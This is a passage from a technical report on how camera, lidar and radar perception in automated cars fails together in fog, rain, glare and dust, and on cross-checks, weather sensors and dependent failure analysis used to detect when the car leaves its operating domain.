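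Airborne dust behaves more like fog. It scatters light, so the camera loses contrast and the lidar may record the cloud itself as a dense group of points. Dry dust grains are far smaller than a radar's wavelength and absorb little of the radar's energy.

| | Camera | Thermal camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Distant objects fade | Benefit depends on droplet size | Weak returns, false points nearby | Almost unaffected |
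| Low sun | Pixels saturate | Slightly affected | Some added noise | Unaffected |
| Heavy rain | Drops and spray blur the image | Wet surfaces differ less in temperature | Fewer returns from cars and road | Weaker returns, false detections nearby |
| Airborne dust | Distant objects fade | Better than a camera if the dust is fine | Dust can look solid | Almost unaffected |
| Mud or ice on the sensor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Weakened or blocked |

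The last row shows that sensors that use different physics can still fail from a common cause. A truck that throws slush over the front of the car can cover the camera, lidar and radar together.

### Three sensors in the same rain and fog

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, measured these effects in an indoor test hall. They set up a camera, a 128-line lidar and a 77 GHz radar, and drove a white compact SUV towards them from 20 m away at 15 to 20 km/h. They repeated the drives in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 m, both in daylight and in darkness.

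The radar detected the SUV with many data points in every condition, though with the fewest in heavy rain. It also detected the raindrops themselves, up to about 5 m away in light rain and 11 m in heavy rain. Weather degraded the lidar data much more. The lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in front of it in dry air, about 8,000 in rain, partly because puddles deflected the beams, and about 2,000 in fog. A neural network that looked for the SUV in the daytime camera images was much less confident in fog until the SUV was close. In the dark, it often failed to find the SUV whatever the weather, because nothing was illuminating the SUV.

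Some simple measures of sensor health improved in the fog. The average strength of the lidar's returns was highest there, because droplets right in front of the sensor reflected so much light. The overall contrast of the camera images, meaning how widely brightness varies across the whole frame rather than the contrast of a distant object, was also highest in daytime fog. Sezgin and colleagues note that this contrast result applies to their particular hall. A check that treated strong lidar returns or high overall contrast as signs of a clear view would have passed both sensors while their detection of the car was failing.

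The experiment supports the prediction that fog degrades camera and lidar together while radar keeps working. It is less informative about radar on a highway, because the heavier rain should remove only about a quarter of the radar return at 20 m, compared with 88% at 150 m. The target was also a car, which reflects much more radar energy than a person. Sezgin and colleagues report each sensor's average performance, not how often the sensors failed at the same moment.

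### When one sensor exposes another

A second modality can help even if the car can't drive on it alone. If the radar detects an object 80 m ahead and the camera network detects nothing in the lane, one of them is wrong. If this keeps happening with objects that the camera would normally detect, the camera's view has most likely become worse. Cross-checking the two lists of objects therefore supplies the domain check with evidence that isn't available from the camera network's output.

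The strength of this evidence depends on how often the sensors disagree in good conditions. In a hypothetical example, the camera misses 1% of the cars that the radar detects within 80 m in clear air, and 60% of them in fog outside the ODD. A disagreement is then 60 times as likely in the fog. If the check started with a 1% probability that the automated car was in such fog, one disagreement should raise it to 38%, and a second, about a different detected car, would raise it to 97%.

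Radar makes this harder because it produces ghost targets. Its waves can bounce off a guardrail or a tunnel wall before returning, and the software then places an object where there is none. If 5% of the radar's reported objects are ghosts, a disagreement in the same example is only about 10 times as likely in fog as in clear air. One disagreement raises the probability of fog to 10%, and two raise it to 52%. The check could wait for more disagreements, but the car would keep moving in the meantime. Waiting also may not rule out a ghost, since a guardrail can produce the same one for several seconds.

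Radar is also poor at identifying objects. A metal plate on the road or a bridge above it can return a strong signal, and a conventional radar may not measure height well enough to tell either from a stopped car. Radar does not detect painted lane markings either, so it can't be used to detect when the camera has lost the lane. Lidar often can detect the markings, because paint reflects more light than asphalt, but not through dense fog.

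Antonante and colleagues tested cross-checking in a driving simulator. The simulated car's radar detected a deer on the road, but its camera and lidar did not. Comparing the radar with the camera triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. They repeated the scenario ten times at different times of day and in different weather, including fog and rain. The alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

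This is a good result for a slow car, but it doesn't transfer directly to a highway. At a constant 8.43 m/s, the car travels about 61 m in 7.19 seconds. The highway system covers that distance in two seconds at 30 m/s and needs 75 m to brake. In the simulation, the alarm also stopped for a while when the deer left the radar's field of view. Only the camera and lidar could then have detected the deer, and both missed it, so they agreed just as they would on a clear road.

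*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor whose rules have the same weakness. The monitor compares the objects that a camera and a lidar find in a zone around the car. If neither finds anything, it reports that the sensors are consistent, even if fog has hidden a stopped car from both. They tested the monitor on a stationary model car, using a wooden figure and a toy-sized traffic light. It worked as intended in all three scenarios, but none of them blinded both sensors.

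This kind of cross-check also needs an object to detect. On an empty road, the radar and camera lists match in any weather, so the car may enter fog without an alarm and get the first evidence of it only when there is an obstacle ahead. A check that measures lost contrast can raise an alarm earlier, so the two methods would complement each other even if neither had an especially low miss rate.

### Choosing the second sensor

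Which added sensor helps most depends on the weather that causes the joint failures. Check A from the earlier table misses mostly in glare, and it fails together with perception in 3.31% of out-of-domain time. Suppose that adding a radar cross-check would expose 80% of the remaining failures in all weather, while a lidar cross-check would expose 80% in glare but only 10% in fog.

| | Original mix of weather | Foggy region |
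|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 3.31% | 0.90% |
| With radar | 0.66% | 0.18% |
| With lidar | 0.88% | 0.81% |

The percentages are joint failure rates. Outside the ODD, the foggy region has 90% night fog, 10% day fog and no glare. In the original mix, lidar does almost as well as radar because glare causes most of the joint failures. In the foggy region, radar removes four-fifths of the risk and lidar only a tenth. A carmaker that tested both designs in a sunny region could reasonably choose lidar and later find that it added little on a foggy coast.

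### Which sensor to trust

When the camera and radar disagree, the car can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. If it always followed the radar, it would brake for every false radar detection, and if it always followed the camera, the radar would be useless in fog.

With more than two sensors, software can use the pattern of disagreements to infer which one has failed. If the radar and lidar both report an object and the camera does not, a camera fault is the simplest explanation. Antonante and colleagues ran 18 such comparisons between camera, lidar, radar and the combined output, and trained a probabilistic model to infer which components had failed. Its inferences about individual failures were correct 93.3% of the time. A much simpler rule, which always attributed the fault to the sensor that the designers considered less reliable, reached 92.4%. The designers ranked radar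 as the most reliable and the camera as the least.

They also calculated how many simultaneous failures the comparisons could identify with certainty. The number is five if a comparison always reveals a failure in either sensor, but three if two sensors can fail in the same way and still agree. If any failure might go unnoticed, no identification is guaranteed. Fog that impairs several sensors in the same way therefore degrades both their data and the method's ability to infer which sensors have failed.

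A domain check has an easier task than a system that must keep driving normally, because it can respond to an unexplained disagreement between sensors by slowing down, whichever one is wrong. Antonante and colleagues found that simple rules were good enough to detect a failure, although the more complex model helped identify which component had failed. Slowing down at every unexplained disagreement means that ghost detections will sometimes slow the car unnecessarily. Musk's complaint that ordinary radar made Tesla's combined system worse may reflect a version of this problem, and it is a fair objection to a design that lets every radar detection trigger hard braking.

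### How fusion can bring dependence back

Many cars combine data from their sensors before identifying objects on the road, a method called sensor fusion. A network might take in camera images, lidar points and radar returns and produce one list of objects. Fusion can outperform any single sensor, and Possenti and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved detection in fog.

A jointly trained network can also make the sensors dependent on each other again. If nearly all its training data come from clear weather, when the camera is the best guide to whether an object is real, the network may learn to ignore a radar return unless something in the image supports it. In fog, the radar still detects a stopped car, but the image no longer shows it, so the network leaves the car off its list of detected objects. The camera's failure has cascaded through the software even though the radar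 still works.

Fusion can also hide disagreement between the radar and camera from the domain check if the check receives only the final fused list. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods that give less weight to degraded data can keep perception working but do not by themselves identify the faulty sensor. A carmaker can preserve the evidence of disagreement by sending each sensor's own detections to the check while using the fused list for driving. Training the network with individual sensors switched off or degraded should also make it less reliant on the camera, though only tests can show by how much.

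### The argument from p²

Weast (2020), who worked at the chipmaker Intel, objects to fusion for similar reasons in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. He argues that a single channel built to use camera, radar and lidar together has redundancy but no independence. If mud covers the camera, the channel loses information it was designed to rely on. He proposes a stronger form of separation, with one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar alone.

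If two subsystems each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². Weast takes 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the probability that a human driver has an injury crash in an hour. Two independent subsystems that each failed with this probability would fail together with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 50,000 times lower. The same reasoning makes testing look manageable. If the goal is 10 million hours between dangerous failures, two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would be more than enough, since the product of the two figures is 100 million.

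Separate subsystems are a sensible way to pursue independence because they prevent a blinded camera from corrupting the fused result. In glare or darkness, the radar-and-lidar subsystem may work perfectly while the camera subsystem is useless. But the argument depends on the subsystems failing independently, which a carmaker would need to establish. Fog is a counterexample because it degrades both the cameras and the lidar. Weast's objection to the three-sensor channel then applies to the radar-and-lidar subsystem, because a system designed to drive with both sensors may not be able to drive with radar alone.

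Even rare fog can largely determine how often both subsystems fail together. Suppose each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10,000, and all these failures occur in dense fog, which is present in one hour out of 1,000. Each subsystem then fails in 10% of foggy hours. If the failures are independent within the fog, both subsystems fail in 1% of foggy hours, or one hour in 100,000 overall. This is 1,000 times p², the rate expected if the failures were independent across all hours. The excess is the covariance from the difficulty-function model, and it arises even though the subsystems share no sensors.

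Multiplying hourly probabilities also leaves out how long the failures last. Two independent failures of one second each may fall in the same hour without overlapping, so p² can overstate the risk from brief glitches. Failures caused by fog start at about the same time and can last until the car leaves the fog.

### What correlated errors do to p²

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, replace the assumption of independence with a measured correlation. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then:

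P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is 0 if the failures are uncorrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With p = 10⁻⁴, a correlation of 0.01 raises the joint probability from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶. Meeting Weast's goal of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would require a correlation below about 0.001, but in the fog example above it is 0.1.

They then trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs, and recorded when both made a mistake on the same image. The correlation between the errors was 0.71 to 0.74 with the same training data and 0.57 to 0.66 with separate training data. Changing the networks' design or random starting values made almost no difference. They also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, and found that the errors were still correlated among images of similar difficulty. For pairs with separate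 data and different designs, the lowest correlation in any group was 0.23.

The researchers could train the networks to make different mistakes, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72% when they pushed the correlation between those mistakes below 0.3. Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Five networks that each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25 without any special training.

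In a car, with a correlation of 0.25 and p = 10⁻⁴, the second subsystem would reduce the risk by a factor of about four, instead of the 10,000 expected from independent failures. Gottschalk and colleagues state that their findings do not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit. The single-network error rates in their test were also around 18% to 30%, and correlations at such rates may not hold for failures that happen once in thousands of hours. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that ρ is zero, but it does not provide a value for real sensors. The true value could be far lower in glare, and higher for camera and lidar in fog.

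### Three driving systems in the same scenes

A test of three complete driving systems gives more reason for optimism. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) ran them through the same simulated traffic at a crossroads. Apollo and Autoware.Auto detected objects with lidar, and openpilot used a camera. A script drove the car in every run, so each system received the same scenes regardless of what it would have decided.

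Apollo missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto 4 and openpilot 17. These numbers are not a fair ranking, because Apollo was designed for city streets, Autoware.Auto for parking and openpilot for highways. Even Apollo sometimes failed when another system did not. In one scene, it detected a cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto had tracked the cyclist since the bicycle reached the crossroads. Both systems used lidar, so the type of sensor did not cause the difference. Whether two systems fail together can depend on whether their software was developed separately or trained on similar data, as well as on whether their sensors differ.

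Every scene had good light and clear weather. The test therefore shows that the systems can compensate for each other's ordinary mistakes, but it included nothing that could have degraded all of them at once. Fu and colleagues did find another kind of common cause, an overloaded graphics processor, which could make the software drop a video frame and miss one or more objects. They ran the three systems one after another, but in a car that runs them together on one processor, a crowded junction might slow them all down even if their sensors differ.

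Their study of real driving also found that, in reports to California's motor vehicle department for 2021, functional insufficiencies led to five times as many disengagements, in which automated driving ended, as system faults did. This suggests that a redundant second channel has to succeed in scenes where the first works as designed but still gets the wrong answer. A channel that takes over only when the first one breaks would not address the disengagements caused by functional insufficiencies.

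### Causes that cross all three modalities

Different sensors can fail together for reasons other than weather. Possenti and colleagues sort faults in cameras, lidars and radars by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Several of the faults affect all three sensor types. Vibration can shift the sensors relative to each other, and delays can give their data the wrong timestamps. In a car travelling at 30 m/s, a timestamp error of 0.1 seconds misplaces a stationary object by 3 m. A cross-check between sensors may then treat one object as two. If engineers loosen the matching rule to avoid these false alarms, real disagreements become harder to detect.

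The taxonomy also includes compound faults, such as fog together with a camera and lidar that have drifted out of alignment. The fog leaves fewer objects for the software to match, and the misalignment makes the remaining matches less reliable. This is plausible, but Possenti and colleagues derived the combinations from the individual faults and did not observe them in failing vehicles. Engineers can use the list to choose which combinations to test, but not to estimate how often they occur.

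For such tests, they released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The software processes each sensor's data separately, and many of its severity levels are rough estimates, so selecting "severe" fog for both camera and lidar may not simulate the same fog. To test fog as a common cause, engineers would have to apply the same extinction coefficient to the camera and lidar data at the same moment, and leave the radar data almost unchanged.

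## Sensors that measure the weather directly

Cross-checking the camera against radar reveals fog only when the radar has an object to detect. Instruments that measure the weather directly also work on an empty road. They do not have to recognise a car or a lane marking, so a gap in a vision network's training data does not affect their readings. However, none of them measures whether the car's perception can find a stopped vehicle.

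### A signal that grows with the fog

A forward-scatter meter contains an infrared lamp and a light detector that point at the same small volume of air from different directions. According to Heyn, Lönnqvist and Linna (2018), in *Uncertainty Sources That Limit the Precipitation Identification / Quantification*, the light typically has to turn by 30° to 50° to get from one to the other. In clear air, almost none of it does. In fog, droplets scatter part of the beam into the detector, and twice as many droplets scatter about twice as much light. The signal S is therefore proportional to the extinction coefficient σ:

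S = kσ, so V = ln(20) × k / S

The constant k, which converts scattering to extinction, comes from calibration. *Evaluation of the Vaisala FD12P 1.91s firmware with insect filtering*, a report by the Dutch weather service KNMI, notes that the FD12P needs this conversion because it measures scattering, not extinction. The right value of k can differ between fog, snow and dust.

A lidar can also measure fog, because droplets reflect a little of each pulse. But the pulse crosses the fog on its way out and back, so the echo from fog at distance R is proportional to σ · exp(−2σR). As the fog thickens, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. The table below, calculated from these formulas, compares both signals with the contrast of a car 100 m ahead.

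| Visibility | Car's contrast in the camera image | Scatter meter's signal | Lidar echo from fog 10 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 37% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 150 m | 14% | 1 | 1 |
| 75 m | 2% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 30 m | 0.005% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 15 m | Almost 0% | 10 | 0.3 |

(The last two columns are relative to the value at 150 m.)

The scatter meter's signal is strongest in conditions where the camera cannot detect the car at all. If the meter misses less often as perception failures become more common, the covariance from the difficulty-function model is negative. The same pattern made check C the safest of the three invented checks.

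The lidar echo loses this advantage early, because it peaks at σ = 1/(2R). That is a visibility of about 6R, or 60 m for fog 10 m away. A check that used only the strength of this echo could not tell a visibility of 30 m from one of 150 m. Inside a scatter meter, the light crosses perhaps 0.3 m of fog, so the signal peaks only when visibility falls to about 1 m. The electronics reach their limit before that. Campbell Scientific's *CS120 Atmospheric Visibility Sensor*, for example, has a specified range of 10 to 30,000 m. A signal at the meter's maximum is still good evidence of fog, as long as the software doesn't discard the reading as a fault.

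### A visibility meter on a car roof

Dirt is a more serious problem than saturation. Heyn and colleagues, who worked for a maker of these instruments, explain that if the windows of a scatter meter transmit only 90% of the light, the measured extinction coefficient is 90% of its true value. The meter then reports a visibility of 140 m in fog as 156 m, and the highway system's check does not detect the fog. If road grime blocks half the light, visibility has to fall below 75 m to trigger the alarm. The truck that throws spray onto the windshield can also dirty the meter, so both channels can fail from the same cause even though they share no parts. Heyn and colleagues consider it essential for the instrument to measure the dirt on both windows and correct for it.

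Other disturbances make the sensor underestimate visibility. Direct sunlight adds noise to the detector's signal, and insects scatter light as droplets do. In one example, a swarm at sunset reduced the reported visibility from more than 30 km to 3 or 4 km for about half an hour, which would not trigger a limit of 150 m.

Airports also use transmissometers, which measure how much of a light beam gets through a known distance of air. Dirt on the optics makes them underestimate visibility, which is the safer error. However, a car is too short for a transmissometer. Over a 2 m path, fog with a visibility of 150 m removes only 4% of the light, and a thin film of dirt could remove as much.

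The US Federal Highway Administration's *Environmental Sensor Systems for Safe Traffic Operations* (1995) describes a test in which engineers mounted a prototype scatter meter half a metre above the roof of a Minnesota road-department vehicle and drove it around Duluth between March and July 1994. The meter measured visibility below 500 m during 16 periods, and video recordings confirmed low visibility in all of them. Tunnels and oncoming headlights did not disturb the readings.

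The meter was less accurate at measuring actual distances. One foggy morning, the engineers parked the vehicle beside a row of signs at known distances and compared the meter's readings with the farthest sign visible on video.

| Time | Visibility from the signs | Average meter reading | Result with a 150 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50 | 67–80 m | 102 m | Alarm |
| 7:55 | 100–150 m | 133 m | Alarm |
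| 8:00 | 80–100 m | 213 m | Miss |

The manufacturer suggested that the body of the instrument had thinned the fog as the wind carried it across, before it reached the measured volume. This "fog-shadow" effect always makes the meter overestimate visibility. On a moving car, the air comes mostly from the front, so better placement might solve the problem. Three comparisons within ten minutes are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and current meters may be better than a prototype from 1994.

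The same study compared four roadside meters with video on 13 days of poor visibility. Between 13% and 55% of their readings fell within the range that observers judged from the video. Recalibration raised this to between 45% and 57%. On the one day with blowing snow, the meters disagreed strongly with the video. The study's meteorologist thought the snow might have hidden the signs near the ground while the air was clearer at the meters, several feet higher. A meter on a car roof could miss a low layer of snow or fog in the same way.

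Manufacturers' accuracy figures are hard to compare because there is no standard test method for visibility (Crosby, *Visibility Sensor Accuracy*). A carmaker would have to test the meter on its own vehicle, at the speeds the vehicle will drive.

### Water on the glass and vapour in the air

Many cars already have a rain sensor to control the wipers. EVKX's *Rain Sensor* describes the usual design, in which a module behind the windshield, near the mirror, shines infrared light into the glass. A dry outer surface reflects most of the light back to a detector. Where a drop touches the glass, some of the light escapes, so the signal falls.

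Rabiei, Haberlandt and colleagues (2013), in *Rainfall estimation using moving cars as rain gauges*, tested two such sensors under sprinklers that produced 9 to 98 mm of rain per hour. Straight-line fits between each sensor's readings and those of a rain gauge accounted for 73% and 84% of the variation in rainfall. The speed of a car's automatic wipers accounted for only 50%, compared with 92% when a person in the driver's seat operated the wipers to keep a clear view. Rabiei and colleagues suggest the automatic wipers may have done worse partly because their sensor measures a single spot, which may not represent the whole windshield. For the same reason, a domain check could receive a low reading while a large drop sits in front of the camera.

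Driving also changes the reading, because a moving windshield runs into more drops. Rabiei and colleagues give the ratio of water on a moving sensor to water on a stationary, level one as:

(u / v) · sin θ + cos θ

u is the car's speed, v is the speed of the falling drops and θ is the angle of the glass from the horizontal. At 30 m/s, with drops falling at 5 m/s onto glass at 45°, the ratio is about 5. But in the laboratory, the measured ratio stopped rising at about 20 km/h, so any correction for highway speed must be tested separately. Whether to correct the reading depends on its purpose. Rain in the air weakens lidar and radar signals, but water on the glass blurs the camera image, so the uncorrected reading may better indicate the camera's condition.

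A rain sensor does not measure fog, dust or glare, and it shares the windshield and wipers with the camera. This sharing is partly useful, because truck spray that wets the glass in front of the camera also reaches the sensor. But wax or damaged glass can spoil both the sensor's measurement and the camera's image. Mercedes-Benz says it places another wetness sensor in the wheel well of cars with its DRIVE PILOT highway system. This sensor does not depend on the windshield, but it is better suited to detecting a wet road than a blurred camera.

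Humidity and temperature sensors provide weaker evidence of fog. Together they give the dew point, which is the temperature at which water vapour begins to condense. Fog becomes likely when the air temperature is close to the dew point. However, the humidity reading stays near 100% whether visibility is 50 m or 500 m, because the sensor measures vapour, not droplets. Air can also be saturated after a shower without fog. These sensors share almost no causes of failure with the camera, but on their own they would cause many false alarms. They may be more useful for predicting condensation on the windshield, which forms when the glass is colder than the dew point.

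### Measuring fog with the driving lidar

A lidar check can tell thin fog from dense fog by comparing echoes from two distances. After correction for the normal weakening with distance, the echo from fog 20 m away is exp(−20σ) times the echo from 10 m. This ratio falls steadily as the fog thickens, from 67% at a visibility of 150 m to 14% at 30 m, but in very dense fog the farther echo becomes too weak to measure.

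Perception software may discard the data that this method needs. In the lidar simulation that Panwar and colleagues used, a nearer point in the fog replaces an object's return whenever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's. Removing such points as noise makes sense for perception, but a domain check should receive them first. The echoes also depend on droplet size, which *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) includes in its model of the signal, so a single conversion from echo to visibility may be wrong in some kinds of fog.

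Developers can calibrate a lidar in a fog chamber. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes a chamber where nozzles spray droplets until visibility drops to 10 m. The fog then clears over about ten minutes while transmissometers record visibility as it rises past 300 m.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, calibrates its visibility estimates with dedicated instruments on real roads. Waymo (2021) reported that some of its cars carried extra weather stations to measure fog. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes combining data from visibility sensors with data from the cars' ordinary cameras, lidars and radars to produce a numerical measure of visibility. The cars can then estimate visibility with the sensors they use for driving. This estimate is less independent than one from a separate meter, since mud on the lidar can affect both the fog measurement and the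 detection of objects. But fog itself affects these two uses of the lidar in opposite ways, because the droplets that weaken the signal reflected from another car also produce echoes that reveal the fog.

### Predicting glare from the time and place

A car can predict low sun without any optical sensor. The sun's elevation h above the horizon follows from:

sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

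Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and H is the time from solar noon at 15° per hour. On the spring equinox, δ is zero. At 50° north, about five and a half hours after solar noon, H is 82° and the sun is 5° above the horizon. A similar formula gives its compass direction as 264°. A car driving due west, at 270°, has the sun within 6° of its heading.

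If the check raises an alarm when the sun is at or below 5° and within 10° of the heading, the alarm on this road starts about half an hour before sunset, however badly the sun blinds the camera. The calculation shares no lens, glass or training data with the camera. It needs a correct heading, which should come from satellite positioning or a compass, because a heading based on landmarks in the camera image would make the check depend on the camera again. It also needs the slope of the road. On a 5% climb, the car points upward by almost 3°, so a sun 5° above the horizon is only about 2° above the direction of travel.

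The prediction is false whenever something blocks the sun. Clouds block it for hours at a time, and a building 100 m ahead blocks it if the roof is 9 m above the camera. If the sun is in the alarm zone for 1% of driving time and something hides it for 60% of that, the check raises a false alarm for an average of 22 seconds per hour of driving. The false alarms cluster, so a commuter driving west on a cloudy evening might lose the system for half an hour.

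A simple light sensor could prevent many of these alarms. According to EVKX, rain-sensor modules often include sensors for light or the sun's heat. If the check required strong direct light as well as the right geometry, it would no longer raise an alarm under cloud. However, it could then miss some cases, such as when a roof rack shades the light sensor but the sun still reaches the camera.

The calculation also misses reflections from a wet road or a glass building, which can dazzle the camera when the sun is elsewhere. The 10° limit is specific to one camera, because cameras from different suppliers respond differently to glare (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*).

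Even so, the potential benefit is large. If the sun calculation caught 95% of check A's misses in glare, the joint failure rate would fall from 3.31% of out-of-domain time to 0.46%.

### Measuring weather is not measuring perception

The strongest argument against dedicated sensors is that they measure visibility, when the driving system needs a measure of whether it can detect a person or a stopped car. Someone has to determine the lowest visibility and the highest rain rate at which a particular perception system still works, and these limits can be wrong even when the weather reading is perfect.

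In *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a monitor that uses the rain rate to look up how far the car's lidar can detect objects, then limits the speed so that the car can stop within that distance. They derived the detection distances from a test with a lidar and three targets.

| Rain | Detection distance | Speed limit |
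|---|---|---|
| None | 174 m | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 mm per hour | 90 m | 41 km/h |
| 8 mm per hour | 105 m | 43 km/h |
| 16 mm per hour | 120 m | 47 km/h |

According to these figures, the lidar's range increases as light rain becomes heavy, so the monitor lets the car speed up. The increase is probably an artefact of the test, because heavier rain removes more of a lidar's signal. *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* tested camera, lidar and radar on a 200 m track in Virginia, at average rainfall rates of 21 and 40 mm per hour, and found that detection generally became worse as the rain increased. A more accurate rain gauge would not correct the table, because the error is in how the table relates rain to detection.

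New perception software can also change how well a vehicle detects objects at a given scatter meter reading. Training on foggy images can help a detector find many more vehicles at the same visibility, as in the simulations by Panwar and colleagues, but it would not change the meter's reading. The meter contains no neural network, but its alarm threshold can still share perception's weaknesses. If developers choose the threshold using a test set that contains few people in dark clothes, the alarm may come too late for those people.

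A weather sensor, like any check that measures conditions at the car, cannot warn of a fog bank 80 m ahead. It may also react slowly once the car is in the fog. The meter in the 1994 test took a reading every two seconds, in which time the highway system travels 60 m. The driving lidar may detect an echo from the bank at a distance, but exhaust or spray can look similar. Reports from other cars can also help. Waymo combines its fleet's measurements into a map that tracks fog as it moves across San Francisco, where conditions can differ considerably over short distances. Such a map could warn a car about fog around a bend, but only if another car had driven there recently.

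### Alarm if either does

A camera-based check is more relevant than a weather sensor because it uses the same light as perception. A smear on the glass in front of the camera may change the image statistics, but it does not affect the scatter meter, humidity sensor or sun calculation. A weather sensor is more independent, however, because glare or a mistake in a vision network usually does not affect its measurement.

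To comply with its California permit, DRIVE PILOT needs evidence of both the weather and its effect on the system. The California Department of Motor Vehicles excludes heavy rain and heavy fog from the permit, along with any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) describes detecting bad weather with "several dedicated sensors" and by continuously monitoring how well the vehicle's sensors perform.

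The simplest way to combine two checks is to raise an alarm if either one does. The invented example below pairs check A with a set of weather sensors. The table assumes that their misses are independent when perception is failing, and that their false alarms are independent inside the ODD.

| | Coverage | False alarms per hour inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 64% | 18 seconds |
| Weather sensors alone | 80% | 54 seconds |
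| Alarm if either does | 93% | 72 seconds |
| Alarm only if both do | 51% | 0.3 seconds |

The "either" rule misses far fewer failures, but it spends almost as much time in false alarm as the two checks combined. That time can never be less than the worse check's, however strongly the two are correlated. The gain in coverage is less certain, because coverage stays at 80% if check A also misses every failure that the weather sensors miss, which could happen when road spray dirties everything at once.

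Developers could make both checks less sensitive until the total false-alarm time returns to 18 seconds. If that lowered coverage to 58% for check A and 65% for the weather sensors, the pair would still catch 85% of failures, compared with 64% for check A alone. Comparing the pair with check A alone is fair only at equal false-alarm rates, because adding a sensitive but unreliable sensor always raises coverage but also adds unnecessary alarms.

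The car could also make false alarms less disruptive by slowing down when one check raises an alarm, and asking the driver to take over only if the other check does too or the first alarm persists. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s reduces the braking distance from 75 m to 33 m. A false alarm caused by a cloudy sunset would then add a few minutes to the trip instead of ending automated driving.

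## What evidence supports a claim of independence

The 93% coverage of the combined checks depends on their misses being independent, and the example doesn't show that they are. A carmaker can support such an assumption by searching the design for shared causes of failure and by counting how often the components fail together. The search is cheaper and usually comes first, because it helps engineers decide which conditions to test.

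### Searching the design

ISO 26262 calls this search dependent failure analysis. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together or in succession is not the product of their separate probabilities. Part 9 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), has a clause on the analysis and an annex with a framework for identifying such failures. However, the standard covers only malfunctions, so a team that followed it literally could examine the power supply that perception and the domain check share, find it sound, and never consider fog in front of a working camera.

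Common cause analysis, the equivalent in aviation, also covers events outside the system. Kazula, of the German Aerospace Center, applies it to the air supply of a fuel-cell aircraft engine. The method has three parts:

- Zonal safety analysis looks at how equipment in one part of the aircraft could affect its neighbours.
- Particular risk analysis takes external events, such as hail or a bird strike, and traces everything that each could damage.
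- Common mode analysis checks whether components that the safety argument treats as independent really are.

Particular risk analysis suits fog best because it starts with the event and traces its effects through the whole vehicle. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on common causes, and VDA (2025), a risk-analysis guide from the German car industry, lists common cause analysis among its methods.

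Schematics alone are not enough to support a claim of independence. In *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis*, Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014), engineers at the aircraft maker Saab, point out that most safety analyses use schematics, which do not adequately show the effects of physical installation. For example, a schematic of a car might show the driving camera and a fog camera as two separate boxes, although both look through the same patch of windshield.

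### One camera network and one domain check

Suppose the highway system's domain check has its own neural network but reads the driving camera. The table applies the search to this pair.

| What they share | How one cause could defeat both | What would remove or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting | Slush covers the glass in front of the camera | A second sensor elsewhere on the car |
| Wavelength | Fog or low sun spoils the visible light that both use | Radar, a scatter meter or the sun calculation |
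| Training data | Both networks learned from few images of low sun | A count of training images for each condition |
| Labels | Annotators overlooked people hidden by fog | Labels based on known positions or another sensor |
| Thresholds | Engineers tuned both on the same clear-weather recordings | Tuning and testing on separate recordings that include bad weather |
| Computing hardware | An overloaded processor delays both outputs | A separate processor, or tests in crowded scenes |

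Shared labels are the easiest common cause to overlook. If annotators cannot see a person in a foggy image, they label the road as empty. The driving network then learns that reporting nothing is correct, and a check trained to predict the driving network's errors learns from the same labels that no error occurred. Both networks could score well on a test set with the same labeling mistake, so their scores would not reveal the problem.

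Engineers can make the search more systematic with guidewords, prompts for thinking about how something could go wrong. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts a guideword method from the chemical industry to camera perception. "No" means that perception fails to identify something relevant, "Late" means that it does so too late for safe behaviour, and "Intermittent" means that it finds an object in some images but loses it in others. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes and any safety requirements that follow.

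The example for "Late" is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, where the software detected only 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was in danger of hitting a woman crossing the road. The software had also kept changing its classification of her, an "Intermittent" deviation, and discarded the record of her movement each time.

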